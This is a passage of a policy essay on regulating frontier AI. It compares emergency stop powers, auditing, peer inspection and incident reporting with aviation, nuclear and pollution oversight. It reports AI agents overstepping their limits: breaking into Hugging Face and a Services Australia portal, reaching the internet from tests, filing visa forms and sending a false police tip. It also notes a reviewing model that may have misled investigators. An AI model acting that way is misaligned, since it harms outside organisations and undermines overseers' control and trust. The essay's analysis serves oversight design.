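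| | ARI's plan | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A stop condition in the developer's framework, or present or imminent severe harm | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Similar harm, foreseeable and imminent, from one of three listed causes |
| Who gives the first order | Named senior officials, in an emergency | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court |
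| What it can stop | Development, internal use or release | Development, internal use or release | Release or use |
| How long it lasts | 72 hours, or longer if the government asks a court to extend it | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days, renewable, for a final one | As the court decides |

Under existing American safety law, a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out at once, but officials who find one in a factory ordinarily have to ask a court to stop the work. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, compared the company's proposal to the factory rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should stop the model first and argue about it later.

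The case for acting first depends partly on how long the first order lasts. Suppose a model earns $10 billion a year. A 72-hour halt would cost its developer about $82 million in revenue, so the halt would be worth ordering if it had more than an 8% chance of preventing $1 billion in damage. A 45-day halt would cost over $1.2 billion, more than the damage it might prevent. This simple comparison leaves out deaths and losses to customers, but it supports ARI's approach of a very short order followed by a court's decision. A longer order makes more sense when the possible harm is much larger than $1 billion.

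Anthropic's draft would make orders hard to obtain even in court. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would have to decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. Cimino replied that a power this large needs protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody can use it.

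The July break-in would probably not have met the $1 billion threshold in either bill, as with SB 53. Anthropic took its threshold from California law, and Cimino has said it is probably time to reconsider that figure. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Hashim says Anthropic's draft has better provisions on containment failures and company security than the current FRONTIER Act.

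ARI's stop conditions look more useful for this kind of case. A framework could require a developer to stop a hacking test whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission, regardless of how much damage seems likely. Officials would then have to prove only that the agent did so. Someone would still have to notice the breach, so the plan also needs examiners and protected whistleblowers.

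Both ARI's plan and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model by a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. ARI warns that models trained with fewer operations may eventually match the frontier. This has already happened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Under ARI's plan, the regulator would revise the threshold regularly. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so an emergency order might not cover some of the most capable models.

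### Expertise, delay and political abuse

Critics of government approval doubt that officials could understand the models well enough to judge them. Developers pay far more than governments and employ most of the relevant researchers. A regulator that depends on the industry's knowledge can fail to enforce adequate safety measures, as happened before the Fukushima nuclear accident.

But governments can build some of this expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited technical specialists and tested models from several developers before release. ARI proposes dedicated funding and the special pay rules that American national laboratories use. ARI expects the government to run short of people before knowledge, and would eventually let accredited private verifiers do some of the checking. A regulator also doesn't need to know how to build a model to ask whether its test environment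 is connected to the internet.

Delay is a more serious problem with licensing models before release. NuScale, an American reactor company, spent about $500 million preparing its first design for approval, and the NRC's technical review took about three and a half years. A frontier model would be obsolete before a review that long ended. RANE warns that even the recent restrictions could slow American developers and help Chinese competitors.

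A government can examine a developer's safety practices without starting a new approval process for each model. Under ARI's plan, examiners would already know the company when a new model arrived, and a developer that met the standards could normally proceed. The 30-day access period in the June order is much shorter than a nuclear review. A month still matters to a company whose rivals release models every few weeks, so it makes sense to reserve the longest checks for models with new dangerous abilities.

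The events of June best support the third objection, that politicians would use approval to punish companies they dislike. The James Madison Institute argues that if the White House vets models before release, it can extract concessions from developers because it controls their access to revenue. Requests that begin with safety could later extend to what a model may say. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether American law treats a model's weights as speech, but still recommends that any licensing system protect free speech.

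This danger exists even without a licensing law, since the government had none when it withdrew Anthropic's models. Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the executive order contained the beginnings of a workable system but should have made it mandatory. A statute could also limit what officials may do. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to give written reasons for an order restricting a model and state what would end it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), if the developer challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials might still be able to use export controls again if they gave a different reason.

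The bill's choice of regulator is a weakness. The Commerce Department promotes American business, which gives it a conflict of interest similar to the one Congress tried to end in 1974. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would supervise developers, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint that person and could issue or lift an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement. A separate commission would make safety decisions more independent of the president. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Even this structure offers limited protection. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the members, Christopher Hanson, who said he was dismissed without cause.

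## Private auditors and delegated certification

A regulator of frontier AI would soon run short of people who understand the models. Many regulators in older industries handle the same shortage through delegated certification, in which private parties, sometimes the manufacturer's own staff, certify on the regulator's behalf that a product meets the rules. In other industries, companies must by law hire outside auditors, or they inspect one another. These private reviewers usually know far more than officials do, but they often depend for their pay on the company they are checking.

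### How Boeing came to certify much of the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used private engineers and inspectors for decades. Certifying an airliner involves thousands of decisions about whether particular parts meet particular rules, and the manufacturer's engineers are often best placed to judge. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all this work itself.

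The FAA once appointed individual Boeing engineers to certify parts and dealt with them directly. In 2009 Boeing moved to a system in which the FAA authorised the company, and Boeing chose the engineers, who reported to its managers. Roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw the about 1,500 Boeing employees who worked under this arrangement. The FAA at first kept responsibility for most of Boeing's 91 plans for showing that the 737 MAX met the rules, but by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of them.

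The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The version Boeing first described to the FAA acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The revised system now relied on a single sensor and could act repeatedly if that sensor was wrong.

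Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but Boeing did not give the FAA's certification engineers an updated safety assessment or tell the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, had asked that group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In November 2016 he found in a simulator that MCAS also acted at low speed, and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct what he had told the FAA. In a $2.5 billion settlement in 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

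Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged that the result would be catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX found that at least four of the Boeing engineers authorised to certify the aircraft for the FAA knew about the test, and found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised staff who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

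Faulty sensor readings led MCAS to force down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018, killing 189 people, and of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019, killing 157. Delegation explains only part of the failure. In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

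Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves each engineer Boeing selects and gives those engineers an FAA adviser they can talk to directly. Managers who interfere with the engineers face penalties. Before delegating a decision about a safety-critical feature, the FAA must examine the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Manufacturers must also disclose systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. These changes closely address what went wrong, but an expert panel set up under the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against the authorised engineers.

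### The Gujarat experiment

An outside auditor doesn't share a manager with the engineers, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An experiment in India measured how much that matters.

Since 1996 the most polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to submit environmental audits every year. Each factory hires a private auditor, who measures its pollution and sends the readings to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years from 2009, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors.

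In the first group, each factory got an auditor chosen at random. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory could not offer more money or threaten to go elsewhere. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

The old system produced largely fictitious reports. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, while the independent engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the factory wasn't paying them. So the improvement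 came mainly from the incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

Emissions also fell at the factories under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much factories typically differ from the average). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide.

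The researchers tested random assignment, central payment and rechecking as a package, so their separate effects are unknown. The results also depended on a regulator willing to punish the worst offenders. In a companion study with many of the same factories, doubling the usual number of government inspections hardly changed pollution. The extra visits mostly found smaller violations, which the regulator tended not to punish.

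AI auditors would have a harder job than auditors who measure smoke, because two auditors who disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate can't settle the question with a meter reading. But much of the evidence behind such a judgement can be checked again. A second auditor could rerun a test of hacking ability, or count how many times agents reached the internet in a randomly chosen week of logs.

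### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

In a third approach, American nuclear companies inspect each other. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other companies, who know which shortcuts a tired control-room crew is likely to take. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

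The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' main reason for taking part, which is that an accident at one plant could close every plant. INPO keeps its ratings from the public so that staff will speak openly to inspectors, but it announces them at a yearly meeting of the companies' chief executives. Executives with bad ratings therefore hear them in front of peers whose businesses their plants could ruin. The industry's own insurance also requires INPO membership.

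The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where operators slept on duty, for years, but the plant's owner did little. After the government closed the plant in 1987, INPO's president sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's private pressure worked partly because companies knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stood behind it. INPO's inspectors missed the corroding reactor lid at another plant, Davis-Besse.

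American reactors became more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners lost money whenever a reactor stopped.

AI developers have tried something like peer inspection once, in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published their findings. An AI equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would need much deeper access, including to unreleased models and internal logs. Granting that access would be harder for AI companies than it was for power companies. In 1979 most American electricity companies had regional monopolies and lost nothing by showing a visitor from another state how they ran a reactor. OpenAI's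 methods, by contrast, are worth billions of dollars to Anthropic. AI companies also have less reason to fear that one company's failure will hurt the rest, because a customer who loses confidence in one developer can switch to another. They also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ready to step in.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. Under the plan, private auditors would verify a company's claims about its safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including internal deployment and how managers make safety decisions.

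The plan grades audits by how much they prove, using four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best current practice and want it to be the minimum for every frontier developer. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on unverified claims and assesses risks across the company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the developer. Nobody can yet perform an audit at level 3 or 4, and the plan calls for research and trials to make them possible.

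The Boeing 737 MAX case shows why it helps to state the level of assurance behind a certificate. The FAA relied on Boeing's description of MCAS, so the public didn't realize that the aircraft was certified as safe only if that description was right.

METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in had a similar limit, since OpenAI chose which seven days the reviewers examined. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can generally influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment that uses confidential information. They want auditors to choose their own measures and to have access, in proportion to the level of the audit, to the model's internals, training process, governance records and staff. To protect secrets, a developer could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises.

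A finding about an AI system can also go out of date within days. The plan would attach conditions to each finding and cancel it automatically if any condition stopped being true. If an auditor had approved OpenAI's test environment on condition that agents could not reach the internet, the approval would have lapsed in May. Automatic cancellation would have required automated monitoring, since an auditor who visits twice a year would probably have missed the six weeks between the first sighting and the restart.

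### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

An audit has little effect if a developer can ignore it or find a friendlier auditor. Several proposals would therefore have the government license auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". In this model, the government decides what level of safety it wants, and licensed private organisations compete to work out how to achieve and check it. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that drafts model laws of this kind. In Fathom's statement on the FRONTIER Act, he argues that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods.

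The FRONTIER Act is the main federal proposal for IVOs. Under it, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough. California's SB 53 has no such check on a framework's quality.

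The July text that the U.S. House of Representatives received would give IVOs access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and require them to disclose any limit the developer placed on them. They would assess internal use as well as releases. At least every six months, an IVO would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not privately ask for a more favorable draft first. An IVO would have seven days to report that new information undermined an earlier report, and 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary.

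The bill would also leave a lot to the IVO's judgement. A developer would pass if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and the IVO would propose its own methods for deciding this, which the government would have to approve when licensing the IVO. Boeing's engineers, by contrast, had the FAA's rules to apply. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees the IVO's flexibility as one of the bill's main strengths, because Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon became obsolete. He is probably right about the standards, but an auditor can justify approving almost any model if the test is vague, and it has a reason to do so when the developer is paying.

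Supporters often point to other industries. An August 2026 commentary in Fortune argued that if Boeing found a structural problem in testing, the company wouldn't be the only one to decide whether the aircraft could fly. That is true in law, but in the case of MCAS, the FAA made its decision using facts that Boeing had selected. The bill's access rules have to prevent that arrangement.

The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026. Representative Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte, her Republican partner on the original bill, has not formally joined the new version, and compares it with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a release but would also rely on IVOs for testing.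 The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Any of these bills not passed by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, audits would not begin soon. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. At the state level, Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets a state department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot, and Virginia has told a commission to study the idea. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits failed this year.

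### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The main objection to these plans appears in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published first by AI Frontiers and later by the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank. Developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, so an IVO known for strictness could lose business to a less strict one. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that whoever assessed the risk would lose money by underestimating it.

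The objection already applies to the companies' plans to hire auditors. On 3 December 2026, the heads of the Trump administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed that developers would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as participants. The agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). With four weeks to find an auditor and no licensing rules to follow, a company will probably choose one it already knows.

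| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Access | Consequences of a bad check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's authorised engineers, before 2020 | Boeing | Boeing | Everything their managers let them see | The FAA can withdraw authority; Boeing is liable for crashes |
| Gujarat's old system | The factory | The factory | Measurements on site | The regulator could remove the auditor's approval |
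| Gujarat's new system | Chance | A central pool | Measurements on site | Rechecks, and lower pay in the second year |
| INPO | The industry's institute | All the nuclear companies | The whole plant | An accident could hurt every member |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Loss of licence; very limited liability |

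The threat of losing a licence may not be enough to keep an IVO honest. Suppose an IVO has six clients that each pay it $20 million a year, and that a harsh report gives it a 50% chance of losing the client. A harsh report would then cost it $10 million on average. If somebody discovered that a report was too lenient, the IVO would lose its licence and all $120 million. But if that happened only after a disaster with a 1% chance of occurring, the expected cost of leniency would be $1.2 million. If officials repeated enough of the IVO's work to have a 20% chance of catching a lenient report, the expected cost would rise to $24 million, and the IVO would do better to be strict.

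The bill would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, but would not require it to. The Gujarat auditors, by contrast, knew that someone would come back and measure some of the factories. A rule requiring the department to repeat part of every IVO's work each year, on items it picks at random, would cost little compared with the audits.

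Congress could also copy Gujarat's payment system. The bill already requires developers to pay fees that fund a federal register, so it could fund audits the same way, with the department assigning the IVO. Random assignment only works if there are several competent auditors, and AI has few. Until there are more, the department could at least approve each developer's choice of IVO and stop developers from replacing an IVO during a dispute.

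Auditors' income from other work can also create a conflict of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI. They would also make auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before taking a job with a developer. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the funders of AVERI, which promotes auditing, include an AI insurance company and some non-executive employees of frontier developers, though AVERI regards the employees as people who want more accountability.

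Under the July text, people could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The IVO would not be liable for a catastrophe caused by its carelessness, or for purely financial loss even if it had acted deliberately. This protection seems to cover only catastrophic harm, so a company in Hugging Face's position might be able to sue a careless IVO over a small break-in, even though the victims of a much larger one could not.

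One reason to protect auditors from liability is that the damage from a catastrophe could far exceed what any IVO earns, and few organisations would accept the work if a single honest mistake could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues also favour legal protection for auditors, but only for those who follow established good practice, and they warn against leaving a gap in liability. Congress could come closer to their position by making careless IVOs liable up to a fixed multiple of their fees. An IVO that earned $20 million from a developer might then owe up to $100 million for a negligent report, which would give it a good reason to read the developer's logs.

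## Reporting and investigating incidents

An auditor can ask a developer about an incident only if somebody has noticed and recorded it. In aviation, pilots and other staff can report small mistakes in confidence, and an independent board separately investigates the causes of crashes. AI developers still mostly decide for themselves what to report and what outsiders may examine.

### Confidential reports of mistakes and near misses

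On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had a reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports. NASA still runs the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

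A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may phone the reporter with questions. They then date-stamp and return the part of the form with the reporter's name, and NASA keeps no copy. After removing other identifying details, they can add the account to a public database. If the account describes an urgent danger, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the FAA or the airport but can't order anyone to fix it.

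The returned slip gives pilots a reason to report mistakes such as straying into the wrong airspace. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the mistake was unintentional, the pilot reported it within 10 days, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover accidents, incompetence or crimes such as flying drunk, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names included.

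The Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how often a mistake happens, but they are useful for finding mistakes nobody had thought of.

A system like this might have alerted people outside the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May, perhaps including other developers. It would need a different incentive, though, because AI engineers hold no licence that a regulator could suspend. They have more to fear from their employer, so they would need protection from dismissal. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve, because only a few companies could have reported an agent escaping from a particular kind of test, while thousands of crews could have reported a confusing runway.

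### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1974 because the board often had to criticise the department's own agencies, including the FAA. The NTSB finds the probable cause of an accident and recommends how to prevent another. It does not write safety rules for airlines or prosecute anyone.

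An airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident, and of certain dangerous events that hurt no one, such as a failure of the flight controls. It must then preserve the wreckage, recordings and paperwork until investigators take custody of them. Recordings are sometimes lost anyway. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only the latest two hours of sound and so recorded over the event.

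NTSB investigators lead the inquiry and can subpoena evidence, but they rely on the companies for technical knowledge. The FAA takes part by law, and the board can invite the airline, the manufacturer and the unions. These "parties" must send people with relevant expertise and may not send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. They help collect and check the facts and can propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause.

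The RAND Corporation warned in *Safety in the Skies* (1999) that this system creates conflicts of interest, because a manufacturer may be helping to investigate a crash over which victims' families are suing it. The board can discipline the parties. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to the evidence in the Alaska Airlines case after the company gave journalists unreleased information. Congress has also barred the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives the parties less reason to fight over the wording.

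A final report usually takes one to two years, although the board can issue urgent recommendations sooner. The board can't make anyone follow its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department and explain any refusal. In December 1996, after a fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800, the board urged the FAA to make airliners' tanks less likely to contain explosive vapour. The FAA issued its main rule on this in 2008. Keeping investigation separate from regulation leaves investigators free to blame the regulator, but they still depend on the regulator to act.

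### What AI developers must report

California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws requiring developers of the most capable models to report incidents. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does it cover internal testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
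| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Yes, but not deception in a test designed to provoke it |
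| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | The new AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, on similar terms |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Disputed, because of the research exemption |
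| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | The same events, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As under the Act | Disputed, as under the Act |

The code has the most detailed procedure. After the first report, a company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep its records for at least five years.

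In California, a near miss rarely counts as an incident. The state's reporting requirement for deception can apply even without an injury, so OpenAI's lawyers might have had to consider it in July. They could have argued that the break-in didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An airline, by contrast, must report a flight-control failure even if the aircraft lands safely. The California and New York laws require developers to report incidents to the state, but not to tell the company or agency whose systems a model entered.

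An incident report is more useful if investigators can reconstruct what happened from it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers and deployers keep logs of an agent's actions, documentation of the system, and information about the tools the agent could use. Investigators could ask for this material after an incident, much as the NTSB asks for maintenance records.

### The late disclosures of 2026

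On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The agent retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

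OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

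If California's 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have missed the 27 August reporting deadline by two weeks. But even a 72-hour limit would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because the limit runs only from when the developer finds out. A company that rarely checks its logs therefore gets more time than one that checks them every day. The EU code partly addresses this through provisions for companies to look for serious incidents, and California requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they would identify critical ones. A stricter law could set the deadline from when a developer reasonably should have known about the incident.

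The delay also shows why it matters who receives a report. An airline calls an NTSB line that someone answers at any hour. OpenAI chose whom to email and how to describe the problem, and the agency then lost more time working out what the email meant.

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic did not discover the incidents until late September, and it told the State Department on 8 October. The incidents did little harm. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the department never processed the applications because the model had left fields blank, and that the police treated the tip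 as spam.

Anthropic described the system involved as a "non-frontier research agent". If so, reporting laws that cover only frontier models might not apply to it, no matter how much harm it caused. A weaker model can still send forms to a government, and developers may supervise it less closely because they consider it less dangerous.

The White House responded on 9 October through its Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. It told Anthropic to inform the affected organisations and the public, and to help anyone harmed. It also ordered all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the task force's leaders said. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to requiring anything of the developers.

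The order is broader than any of the laws in the table and would cover the visa forms, but it is also much vaguer. The task force's statement doesn't define an incident or name an office to receive reports, and Curi and colleagues point out that it leaves the penalties unclear. A developer whose agents make thousands of minor attempts to get round restrictions can't tell whether to report all of them or only those that reach someone else's computer. The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but cites no law that would let the government punish a company for failing to report incidents.

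### The terms of the inquiry into the July break-in

OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face break-in itself and, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to check key findings. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research separately examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of that work in unusual detail.

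On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had received and how the agents reasoned. OpenAI had requested one of them, whether the ExploitGym test itself had contributed. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the compromise extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Under similar limits, NTSB investigators could describe what an autopilot did but could not ask why the airline had kept flying after earlier warnings.

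The investigators first spent two days at OpenAI's offices. When they needed more data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, but the investigators focused on the last week, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Some older evidence no longer existed because OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of its internal software service on 6 July, which erased the messages agents had left there. The switch may have been a sensible repair, but in aviation, airlines are not allowed to clear away wreckage before investigators arrive.

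The investigators started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had about 1,300, and the contents of the agents' main message board. They could request more data but not search OpenAI's systems directly. They also talked in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred even its own researchers from using it.

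Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that were too long for three people to get through. The choice was awkward because the same model had played a small part in the attack. They found that it sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

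OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. For example, it limited the published report to 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their findings.

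Anthropic had even more control over a different METR review, which covered part of its August Risk Report. Anthropic could veto publication, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It made no redactions, and METR expected different terms in future because the company had since announced wider access for evaluators. But the review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could judge the report's reasoning better than its facts.

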